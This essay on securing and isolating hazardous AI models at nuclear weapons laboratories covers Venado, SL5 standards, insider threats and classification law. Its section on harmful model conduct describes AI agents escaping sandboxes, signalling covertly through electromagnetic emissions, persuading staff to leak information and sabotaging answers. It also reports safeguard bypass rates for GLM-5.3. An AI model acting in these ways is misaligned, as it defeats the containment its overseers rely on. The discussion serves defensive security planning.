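Los Alamos built Venado in 2024 with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the chip company Nvidia. It has 2,560 chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. Another 920 chips have only ordinary processors. Jason Pruet, then head of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said in *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025) that a typical university might have 50 or 100 GPUs.

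Vox reported Venado's speed as about 10 exaflops, which would make it several times faster than El Capitan. That figure is almost certainly for the less precise arithmetic that AI models can use. On the standard benchmark, which requires high precision, Venado ranked 19th in the world in August 2025 and 22nd by the time of Vox's report.

Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share Venado. They type questions at their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Los Alamos said they would use it to study plutonium aging and to ensure "effective guardrails against biological threats", among other things. Mike Lang, who now runs the AI office, told Vox that AI might help the laboratory find a high explosive that would not go off if dropped, or one without toxic chemicals. He also hoped for weapon parts that were cheaper and safer to make. Neither Lang nor the laboratory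 described a finished result.

Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he told Vox. His account is good evidence that scientists wanted the tool, but weaker evidence that it improved their work. Los Alamos does not appear to have published how many people use the model or how often.

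It is also unclear how much secret information the model can access. Vox wrote that it now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. But Grider showed the reporter a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data too sensitive to keep on an accessible network, so the model presumably cannot reach all the secret data.

A shared model could violate need-to-know restrictions by repeating information from one user's files to another user. The laboratory could avoid this by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model only the files that the person asking is allowed to open. Training it on secret files would be riskier, because the weights would then contain Restricted Data that anyone allowed to use the model might be able to extract. Vox described the records of old nuclear tests as training data for AI, but did not specify whether that meant o3 or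 models that the laboratory builds itself.

### The research that lost its computer

Vox reported that moving Venado to the secure side cut off a number of research projects still running on it. Vox did not name them, but Los Alamos had publicized much of the machine's first-year work, including research on DNA, disease treatment and the reliability of the power grid.

One team used Venado to build an AI model that predicts how materials break. Most earlier scientific models of this kind had fewer than a million parameters, and researchers had to retrain them for each new material. The team's largest model had 3 billion parameters and covered steel, aluminum, tungsten, shale and a plastic-bonded explosive. The work was relevant to bridges and geothermal energy as well as weapons. It is not public whether this project was among those interrupted.

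University researchers without clearances also lost access to Venado. In March 2025 Pruet told Dickman that Los Alamos was giving researchers at the University of California, the University of Michigan and many other universities access to its large machines, such as Venado, and wanted to give more. Less than two months later, the laboratory was restricting Venado to people with clearances.

Los Alamos can fairly say it gave notice that Venado would move to the secure network. Chadwick said this had always been the plan, and the laboratory had said the same in its January announcement (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). New weapons supercomputers usually make this move, though Livermore has tended to keep a smaller companion machine for open users. At Los Alamos, the fracture team already ran most of its physics simulations on Chicoma, an open-science machine, but it had needed Venado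 to train its largest model. According to Vox, the interrupted projects were a big reason for the laboratory's plan to install two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons work and Vision for open science.

### Which model does Venado run now?

The last model that Los Alamos publicly named on Venado seems to be o3, in August 2025. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then. It can update its public service at any time, but running a newer model on Venado requires bringing in new weights by courier or through a transfer service. Los Alamos may have done this without announcing it, but if it has not, weapons scientists are using a model on Venado that is far behind the ones they can use at home.

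No evaluation of o3's answers to classified questions appears to be public, and officials did not let Vox's reporter ask the model anything. The evidence that the model is useful therefore consists largely of statements by the people who installed it.

The closest thing to a published result is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced in June 2026. NNSA designed it with the help of Venado and El Capitan, but o3 may not have been involved. The three weapons laboratories developed it with the factory in Kansas City that makes non-nuclear parts for warheads. In May, they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army test range in Utah.

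NNSA said the project was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. It credited a combination of AI, supercomputing and 3D printing, but did not separate their contributions or name an AI model. The flight tests are evidence that the whole process works, but they cannot show how much of the saving came from AI, since printing parts instead of machining them can save a lot of time and money on its own.

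### The Genesis Mission and the Amazon cloud

NNSA called Aires Tide the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy leads the program, which is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Vox put its budget at $320 million, but *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) put it at $5 billion. The smaller figure probably covers only early funding.

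Much of Genesis is civilian research. It had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Horwath reported that Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13 of them, and even these cover subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the official in charge, has described his goal as an "Internet of Science". Gil also disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis.

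An internet of science is hard to build for laboratories that keep their most important computers off the internet, so NNSA is building a separate network of shared tools for secret work. Its classified cloud with Amazon Web Services, announced on June 30, 2026, was the first cloud authorized for Secret Restricted Data across the whole weapons complex. The cloud is a pool of computing that cleared staff at many sites can share. NNSA said it would host the agency's first Genesis projects and support engineering, simulation and data analysis. The announcement did not name any AI models.

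A cloud like this could let every site query one central copy of a hazardous model. But the cloud is meant to help laboratories and factories work together, and each new site adds people who could misuse the model's answers.

### Other companies' models

Another commercial model had run on a classified computer before OpenAI's was installed on Venado. In April 2024, NNSA began testing whether people could use Claude 3 Sonnet, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to get dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The findings do not appear to be public.

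The partnership later produced a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. It was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic has used it on Claude's ordinary traffic, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. The government's secret knowledge helped make a public model safer in that project, whereas on Venado a public model was installed on a classified system to help with secret work.

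The weapons laboratories also use commercial AI for unclassified work. In May 2024 Sandia became the first site in the weapons complex to give its employees a chatbot for sensitive unclassified questions (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). After a pilot project, Livermore offered Claude to its whole staff of up to 10,000 people. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* listed nuclear deterrence among the subjects Claude would help with. That must have meant the unclassified parts, because even the more secure version that FedScoop said Livermore would get later was for FedRAMP High, a government standard that does not cover classified data. OpenAI's o3 seems to be the only commercial model publicly identified on a weapons laboratory's classified supercomputer.

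Claude's position at Livermore became uncertain on February 27, 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Claude was available across Livermore at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Agencies had six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The department did not answer when FedScoop asked about its plans to phase Claude out.

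On March 26 a federal court in California paused the president's order. The General Services Administration, which buys products for much of the government, then restored Anthropic's models to its catalog (GSA 2026). In August the court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Neither Livermore nor the department appears to have said whether the laboratory's staff lost access to Claude during the dispute or have it now.

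The dispute points to a difference between renting a model and holding a copy. A company that provides its model online can withdraw it, and the government can stop paying for it. The weights on Venado would keep working even if OpenAI and the government fell out. This protects the laboratory if its supplier changes its mind, but also removes one of the few ways a supplier could object to how the laboratory used its model.

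### What the isolation protected

Isolating Venado protected the laboratories' data, but it did not protect the rest of the world from o3. OpenAI still had the original weights and was selling access to the model, so most of the model's abilities were already available to anyone with a subscription. A thief who copied Venado's version could still have run it without OpenAI's monitoring, and the theft would have been a serious commercial loss.

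The copy on Venado might be more dangerous than the public one if someone had modified it. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse certain questions about weapons, which would frustrate a weapons designer or someone studying biological threats. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos seems to have said whether they relaxed those limits.

The scientists using o3 could also use other commercial models, including newer ones, for unclassified work, so Los Alamos did not have to give a Venado account to everyone who wanted a capable model. If a hazardous model existed only on a secure machine, its host would have to turn away people who had no substitute, including some with good medical reasons for wanting access.

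## Which protections still work when the model itself is the hazard?

The weapons laboratories isolate their computers to keep secrets from unauthorized people. An AI host would need the same protection against outsiders trying to steal a hazardous model's weights. But an employee could also copy the weights, an authorized user could misuse the model, dangerous knowledge could leave the facility in the model's answers or in someone's memory, and the model itself could do harm. The weapons program's measures help a great deal against some of these threats and very little against others.

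### Theft by outsiders

An air gap protects model weights about as well as it protects weapons codes, because an intruder on the internet can't reach either. Guards and encrypted links also work the same way whatever the files contain.

A model's weights are very large, which makes them harder to steal over a network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, proposes using hardware to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Even a thief who got past every other control would then take too long to copy them out.

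If outgoing data were limited to 100 kilobits a second, a two-terabyte model would take about five years to transfer out, but a five-page answer would take little more than a second. The limit would do almost nothing to keep dangerous answers in. It would also protect the model only if the model were much larger than the output people legitimately need, as the draft acknowledges.

### Copying by an insider

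All the known cases at Los Alamos began with people who had authorized access, so insiders are probably the threat that the weapons program has handled worst. Clearances, disabled ports and two-person review would all help an AI host too.

The host could also go further by keeping users away from the weights, since a biologist can question a model without opening them, whereas a weapons designer has to open the file that describes a warhead to do her job. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, says that most uses do not require free access to the whole file, so a company can make people go through software that passes on their requests but makes the weights hard to copy. Some of the experts RAND interviewed said the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, but others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

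Administrators are harder to restrict because on an ordinary computer they can read the weights from memory. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which even an administrator cannot read. Thiergart and colleagues reported that current AI chips do not provide all the protection the researchers want. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, and chip companies do not promise that the protection will withstand a physical attack.

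### Misuse by an authorized user

The weapons program's safeguards offer much less protection against an authorized user who asks the model for something harmful. A file on the W87 warhead contains only what its author put there, but a model can produce answers that nobody has seen before, so the host cannot check them all in advance.

A cleared biologist using the model for vaccine research might reasonably ask how a virus could change to escape a vaccine, but the answer would also help someone who wanted to create such a virus. A background investigation can uncover debts or foreign ties, but it reveals little about what she would do with the answer.

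The closest precedent is the rule for Sigma 14 and 15, which requires a specific reason for each document as well as general approval for the category. A host could similarly ask users to justify each line of questioning, and have a second biologist who knows the field well enough check that the questions still match the reasons.

RAND recommended monitoring queries and limiting how many each account can make. But its report was about the theft of weights and did not cover the misuse of legitimate access.

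### Knowledge that leaves in an answer or a memory

Reviewers who understood the subject could catch the model's hazardous answers in outgoing files, but they couldn't check what a person remembers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes the same problem for AI development techniques, some of which people can pass on in a brief conversation or pick up from a screen.

Nuclear weapons laboratories have always had designers who go home every evening knowing secrets, and they rely on vetting, nondisclosure agreements and the threat of prosecution to keep the designers quiet. But a person who memorized a bomb design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make and which governments guard closely.

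The materials for a biological weapon may be easier to get than those for a nuclear weapon. Someone who learned of a weakness in widely used encryption might need only a computer to exploit it. A person who memorized an AI model's answer could therefore be much closer to having a usable weapon than one who memorized a warhead design.

### Harmful conduct by the model

The weapons program has never had to confine a code that might try to escape, but its air gap would still help contain an AI agent that tried. AI agents have recently broken out of environments isolated only by software, and escaping from a system with no network connection would be much harder.

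Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. They expect defenses against foreign states to cover much of this threat, and they left measures specific to misaligned models for later versions of their draft. For example, the draft requires shielding around computers that run protected models. The shielding stops spies from picking up electromagnetic signals, and it would also help if a model learned to send messages by varying those signals.

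An air gap cannot stop a model from persuading someone to carry information out, or from giving answers that are subtly and deliberately wrong.

A non-agentic scientific model is less likely to act harmfully because it has no goals of its own and takes no actions. The other threats remain because they come from people, who already have goals. A thief could also build an agent around the model with a simple program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a chosen result and then takes that action.

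### RAND's security levels

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for model weights, based partly on interviews with more than 30 experts. Each level adds new measures to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
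| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted ways to use the weights, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND wrote at the time that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but disagreed more about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

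The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, published a draft SL5 standard a year later with help from security specialists at AI companies and in government. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. According to a staff profile at MATS, a research training program, the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with leading AI companies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a national effort to reach the same level.

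Important parts of the protection are still missing. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for AI security. The top ten priorities included confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, though a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for security companies that could profit from the recommendations.

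### How SL5 compares with weapons computing

In some ways SL5 is stricter than the rules for El Capitan. RAND's version requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information in special compartments, while El Capitan is not allowed to hold anything above Secret Restricted Data.

The weapons program and the draft standard both let secure sites share an isolated network over encrypted links. But the draft keeps the weights in smaller "Weight Enclaves", each at a single site and with no direct network connection to the others. Anything over the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted disks or similar media. The weapons program's DisCom network, by contrast, was built to move large files quickly between laboratories.

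The draft also sets stricter rules for what comes in. A physicist can put an open-source library on El Capitan within minutes and is responsible for checking it herself. Under the draft, only tested and digitally signed code could run in an enclave, and nobody could write programs interactively there. Software would also screen all outside data for hidden attacks on the model, though Thiergart and colleagues say no available method does this reliably against sophisticated attackers.

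Livermore is stricter than the draft about what goes out. Two trained people must read each text file before it can leave the secure side, whereas the draft relies mainly on limiting and monitoring the flow of data. The draft's approach makes sense for a company mainly concerned about losing the weights, but Livermore's is a better starting point for a model whose answers are dangerous.

The weapons program's greatest advantage is the government's power to investigate people. The draft would have AI companies use a private version of Standard Form 86 and rescreen the people closest to the weights every 13 months. The Department of Energy still requires a new form only every five years, although it also uses continuous vetting. But companies can use only records legally available to them, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether screening based on those records is enough to stop a foreign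 intelligence service. The draft would also let a company's own security chief certify its buildings.

A weapons laboratory would therefore probably be a better host than a company, if it added the draft's chip protections and limit on outgoing data. Few of those additions would be quick, because chip designers need years of notice to build in new security features.

### Who else has a copy?

These measures protect only the copies that the host controls. The government's own laboratories created most American warhead designs, so the government controlled them from the start. But a company that trained a model would still have its own copies, and RAND pointed out that a thief could steal one of those if it was less secure. The o3 model on Venado is an extreme case, since OpenAI was still selling access to the same model.

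Suppose the host's copy has a 1 percent chance of theft each year and the developer's copy has a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is 10.9 percent. Cutting the host's risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce that only to 10.1 percent, so nearly all the extra money spent on the host's security would be wasted.

The host could require the developer to delete its copies, but it would be very hard to prove that none remained. Investigators could not even establish what had happened to Wen Ho Lee's tapes.

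A developer that deleted its copy of the weights could still train a similar model. RAND's 2026 report notes that the knowledge needed to build AI is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so nobody can lock it up like a single file. For sole custody to be useful, the host would also need the developer to agree not to train another such model outside the vault.

### How long would the secret last?

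Restricted Data has no expiration date. More than 80 years after the first nuclear test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Secrecy is only part of the reason, because the materials are also hard to produce. Secrecy has also failed, as when spies helped the Soviet Union build a bomb about four years after the United States did. Still, many details of warhead design have apparently stayed secret for decades.

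AI companies catch up with one another much faster. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models that anyone can download with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. A closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind.

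The lag was longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best downloadable model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed as well as the best closed models had six or seven months before. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

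The research summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the overall gap at about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months between January and May 2026, so it has not shrunk steadily.

A vault might preserve a lead for longer than these figures suggest. The figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release, and Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Competitors also could not train on the answers of a model they had never had access to. A specialized scientific model might depend on data that few others have. But even if the lead were twice the cybersecurity lag measured in October 2026, it would last only 12 to 14 months.

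The host would therefore have to prepare in advance. Implementing SL5 could take six months even after years of preparation, and a Q clearance probably takes five to eight months. If the host began only when the model was ready, its first scientists might get access at about the time anyone could download a similar model.

### Are a few months enough?

Supporters of isolation can reply that a few months may be enough to prepare defenses. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own from start to finish. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Fasano and colleagues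 were assessing their own company's policy, and finding a vulnerability does not fix it. But defenders did get a substantial head start, and Anthropic gave it to them by restricting access rather than by air-gapping the model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues found that it had strong abilities of the same kind and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests.

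*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed why defenders may need more time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for security fixes before users receive them. The AI model GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out how to attack browsers that did not have them yet, and it succeeded against six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore cannot count a flaw as fixed until users have installed the update, and publishing the fix may help attackers in the meantime.

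Some people had already concluded that restricting access would soon stop working. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies no longer thought they could keep these abilities away from malicious users. So many critical vulnerabilities became public in October that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought the risks began to materialize then, but also that the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign of the system working. Nobody knows how much worse the month would have been without the earlier head start.

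Other defenses take longer to prepare. Regulators authorized the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. The US government began looking for encryption that could withstand quantum computers in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. A six-month lead could help defenders start earlier on problems like these, but they probably wouldn't finish in that time. The host would also have to tell them enough about the model's findings for them to know what to prepare for.

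### When could a model be legally secret?

Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, so a new fact about nuclear weapon design would seem to qualify even if it came from an AI model that a private company had trained entirely on public information. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the category to private research, classifying parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed.

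American courts have not settled how far the government can go in restricting the publication of nuclear weapons information. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the appeals court never decided whether the injunction violated freedom of speech.

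It is less clear whether a model's weights could be Restricted Data. The case would be strong if the developer had trained the model on secret weapons files, because users might be able to extract that information. A model trained on public text might only be able to work out the secrets, as a talented physicist could, and the government does not classify a person's ability to do that. But the government could argue that weights that reliably produce weapon designs are themselves data about those designs. A company might then discover that its model had been classified since training ended, and that its own staff were not allowed to handle it.

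No comparable law covers biology or cryptography. For other national security secrets, the government relies mainly on Executive Order 13526, from 2009. It allows officials to classify information about weapons of mass destruction and some scientific subjects, but only if the government owns or controls the information or it was produced for the government. The order also prohibits classifying basic research not clearly related to national security.

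A dispute over bird flu research showed how little power the government may have over private scientists. In December 2011 a federal advisory board recommended that two research teams leave out details of how they had made the virus spread between ferrets, but it could not enforce this. The board later supported publishing revised papers, and both appeared in 2012.

The government can keep its own codes and codebreaking methods secret, but a private mathematician's discovery about public encryption is not automatically classified. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on patent applications, but it doesn't cover discoveries that nobody tries to patent. In 1978 the government issued a secrecy order to George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had invented an encryption device, then withdrew the order after protests.

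Other laws cover part of the problem. Export controls can stop a company from sharing private technology with foreigners, even inside the United States, but they generally do not apply to published information. Teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction is also a crime if the teacher intends the lesson to help with a violent federal crime, but that law does not make the information secret.

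The simplest legal solution may be for the government to commission the hazardous model or take control of it by contract. Officials could then classify any weights and dangerous answers that met the executive order's other conditions. If a company had trained the model independently, the government would usually need the company's consent, unless Congress passed a new law.

Congress could make other dangerous knowledge secret from the moment it exists, as it did for nuclear weapons. But warhead design has few civilian uses, whereas research on viruses can help people make both vaccines and weapons. Under a broad law, a vaccine researcher could make an important discovery and immediately lose the right to discuss it with colleagues.

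## How much usefulness would a scientific model lose in isolation?

A scientific model would reason as well on an isolated computer as on any other. But most people who would find it useful would never get access, it could not query live databases, and its results would reach the outside world slowly. The weapons program has accepted similar losses for decades. The Department of Energy does not seem to publish a figure for what secrecy adds to the cost of its computing, but its budget and choice of machines give some idea.

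### Two machines instead of one

In fiscal year 2026 ASC received $221 million to run its computing centers, including electricity, networks, cybersecurity, system administrators and help desks. It received another $259 million for computers and system software, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Together these make up 55 percent of the program's budget. However, the money pays for open machines as well as secure ones, and some of it covers expenses, such as electricity, that any computing center would have.

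The most visible extra cost is a second machine. El Capitan cost $620 million, and scientists without clearances cannot use it, so Livermore also runs Tuolumne on the open side. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists El Capitan's peak speed as 2,792.9 petaflops. The laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* lists Tuolumne's as 288.9, about a tenth of that. If price rose in line with speed, Tuolumne would have cost about $64 million. The weapons program is paying only $17 million of its cost, and the rest comes from nonproliferation research and a laboratory overhead fund.

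Secrecy does not account for all of that, because open users would need computing time anyway. The waste comes from being unable to share the machines. A cancer researcher waiting for Tuolumne cannot use El Capitan's idle processors, and a weapons designer with an urgent calculation cannot use Tuolumne.

Los Alamos is planning a more evenly matched pair of systems. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Mission would run only classified work and that Vision, for unclassified work, would have similar AI capabilities. The weapons budget includes $250 million for Mission over several years to 2030, but does not list Vision among its major computing equipment. NNSA (2026) expects the two systems to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028.

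Researchers who use Los Alamos supercomputers for unclassified work are meanwhile one machine short. In 2024 Jim Lujan, who managed the laboratory's high-performance computing program, said it would eventually "cleave off a portion of Venado" for classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch*. The laboratory appears to have moved the whole machine to classified work in 2025, cutting off projects that were still running on it. Even if its replacement, Vision, starts on time, those researchers will have waited about two years.

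Moving a machine to the secure side also uses up part of its working life. Livermore allowed about six months between the start of El Capitan's move and regular production, though LeGendre and Bertsch reported that early users were already running classified work during that time. If El Capitan lasts six years, each six months accounts for about $52 million of its purchase price.

An AI host could probably manage with cheaper hardware, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. The Department of Energy has requested $70 million for 2027 for secure AI computing for NNSA at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A host at an existing weapons site would also benefit from the guards already there, while a company building a new vault would have to hire its own. NNSA has more than 2,200 guards across its sites.

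### People who wait and people who never come

Suppose a biologist with a two-year research contract needs a clearance to use the model. If the clearance takes 205 days, the recent government-wide average for Top Secret cases, she will spend more than a quarter of her contract waiting for access.

A host could shorten the wait by accepting the lighter investigation for a Secret clearance. Those cases averaged 92 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which left out the slowest tenth of both Secret and Top Secret cases. Defense contractors would save less time. ClearanceJobs reported that their Secret cases took 59 days to investigate and 117 to decide, only 47 days less in total than Top Secret cases. The investigation is much shorter for Secret cases, but the decision takes almost as long.

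Some of the people a host wants would not apply. The National Academies' 2023 review of the weapons computing program found that the laboratories had serious trouble recruiting and keeping staff. It quoted a 2020 Department of Energy report, which said that a strong new computer science graduate could regularly earn more than $300,000 a year at a large internet company. That was many times what the national laboratories paid. But the Department of Energy report was about the department's open research program, so secrecy does not explain the pay gap.

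Secrecy makes the problem worse by shrinking the pool of candidates. AI's share of new American computer science doctorates rose from 14.2 percent in 2010 to 23 percent in 2019, which should make AI specialists easier to hire. But a growing share of computer science doctorates went to international students, who would normally have to become citizens to get a Q clearance. The National Academies also described increasing restrictions on foreign visitors, foreign staff and international collaboration. They accepted that the laboratories had good reasons to protect sensitive information, but warned that the laboratories could miss the best candidate for a job.

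Isolation would probably reduce the usefulness of a biology model more than that of a weapons code. Few people outside the weapons program have any use for a weapons code, but a capable protein model could be useful in thousands of laboratories, many of them abroad.

### Faults that only insiders can see

Published figures on how much isolation delays software updates and repairs are hard to find. An update can cross Livermore's one-way link in minutes, but information about a fault has to travel in the other direction, which takes longer.

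If a program crashes on El Capitan, it may leave an error log, a text file that two people must review before the manufacturer's engineers can see it on the open side. The crash may also produce a memory dump, a copy of what the program had in memory when it failed. The dump is often more useful to an engineer than the log, but it is a binary file, which cannot leave by the normal route. Several organizations may need the information, because El Capitan's software comes from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Red Hat and the laboratories.

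The laboratory can bring in an engineer with a clearance, or try to reproduce the fault on Tuolumne with harmless data. Such tests are a good reason to keep a smaller open machine of the same design. An AI host could also try to reproduce hardware faults by running a harmless model on a second machine. But if the hazardous model itself began giving strange answers, only people inside could study them.

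### What a connected model can do

Being online gives a scientific model access to outside data and software. For example, scientists can use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology and drug discovery, with a plugin that reaches more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

An isolated host could import copies of much of this material. A million papers of 6,000 words each would take about 40 gigabytes as plain text, well within the capacity of Livermore's one-way service. The largest archives of raw DNA sequences hold many petabytes, so the host would have to choose what to copy. Weekly imports would keep the papers reasonably current. But the model could not search the internet for anything the host had not imported, because a search query is an outgoing message that could carry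 a secret.

The loss would depend on the task. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind on LABBench2, a set of 11 research tasks that includes finding papers, using databases, manipulating DNA sequences and designing laboratory procedures. Isolation would make it harder to find papers and use databases, but would have little effect on manipulating sequences or designing procedures. GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's general models, on six of the 11 tasks. Its lead was largest in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments, which depends more on reasoning than on a live connection.

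In another test, GPT-Rosalind had to predict what RNA sequences would do and design new ones. Compared with 57 earlier scores from human experts, the best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and at about the 84th on design. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have found the answers online. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, but they suggest that a biology model would keep much of its ability in isolation.

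Isolation would hamper experiments more. Suppose a model designs a batch of proteins, a robotic laboratory takes two days to make and test them, and the model uses the results to design the next batch. Ten rounds take 20 days. If each batch has to wait another three days for review and transfer, the ten rounds take 50. The host could avoid the wait by putting the robots inside the secure area, but it could not house every kind of instrument that a research university has.

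### Ageing weights

An isolated model also becomes outdated. OpenAI promises to give approved organizations the latest GPT-Rosalind models automatically as it releases them. One update added the programming and tool-use abilities of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. On an isolated machine, scientists would keep using the old version until someone brought in new weights and tested them.

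Importing recent papers would give an isolated model newer information to look up but would not improve its reasoning. A weapons code can stay useful for decades because it has few competitors, but isolating a hazardous model is justified only while it can do something that public models cannot. Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an isolated model that nobody replaced for a year could be worse than one its users could run at home.

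The hardware also ages. NNSA has traditionally bought a leading supercomputer about every five or six years. *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*, in The Next Platform, quotes the National Academies as saying in 2023 that this approach was unlikely to work in future because the computer industry was changing so fast. A host that wanted current AI models would probably have to replace its chips more often.

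### Bringing in weights or training inside

The simplest way to update the model is to import new weights, which the developer has already paid to train, but the developer would keep its own copy. Training the model inside the isolated facility would avoid leaving a copy outside, but would need a very large secure computer.

El Capitan may be large enough to train a frontier model. AMD rates each of the machine's 44,544 processors at about 980 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, for a total of about 44 exaflops. If a frontier training run needs 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, and El Capitan achieves 30 percent of its rated speed, the run would take 88 days. On Tuolumne it would take more than two years.

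A real run might need several times more computing than this or somewhat less, and developers usually do many smaller experiments first. Meanwhile, weapons designers would have to do without their best machine. The developers would also need clearances, and the training data would have to cross the air gap. At four bytes each, 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take up 60 terabytes. Livermore's tape service would need at least 20 trips to carry them, compared with one for the finished weights.

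AI companies can do all this more easily. The National Academies wrote in 2023 that investments in AI and cloud computing "now dwarf" the Department of Energy's computing programs, as The Next Platform reported. The department has started to spend more on AI for weapons work. It requested $30 million in ASC's 2027 budget and plans about $81 million for 2028, but these are small sums for training frontier models.

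A host could also import a harmless model and carry out only the dangerous part of its training inside, so that the hazardous version would never exist anywhere else. If that part took 1 percent of the computing in the earlier example, El Capitan could finish it in less than a day. This would work if the danger came from a particular set of data, such as experiments on making viruses spread more easily, but not if the imported model was already capable enough to be dangerous.

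### How many people would it take to read the answers?

Every answer that leaves the secure side needs review, so the loss of usefulness depends heavily on how much the scientists want to take out. As a hypothetical example, if 200 scientists each got 50 answers of 1,000 words a day, the model would produce 10 million words a day.

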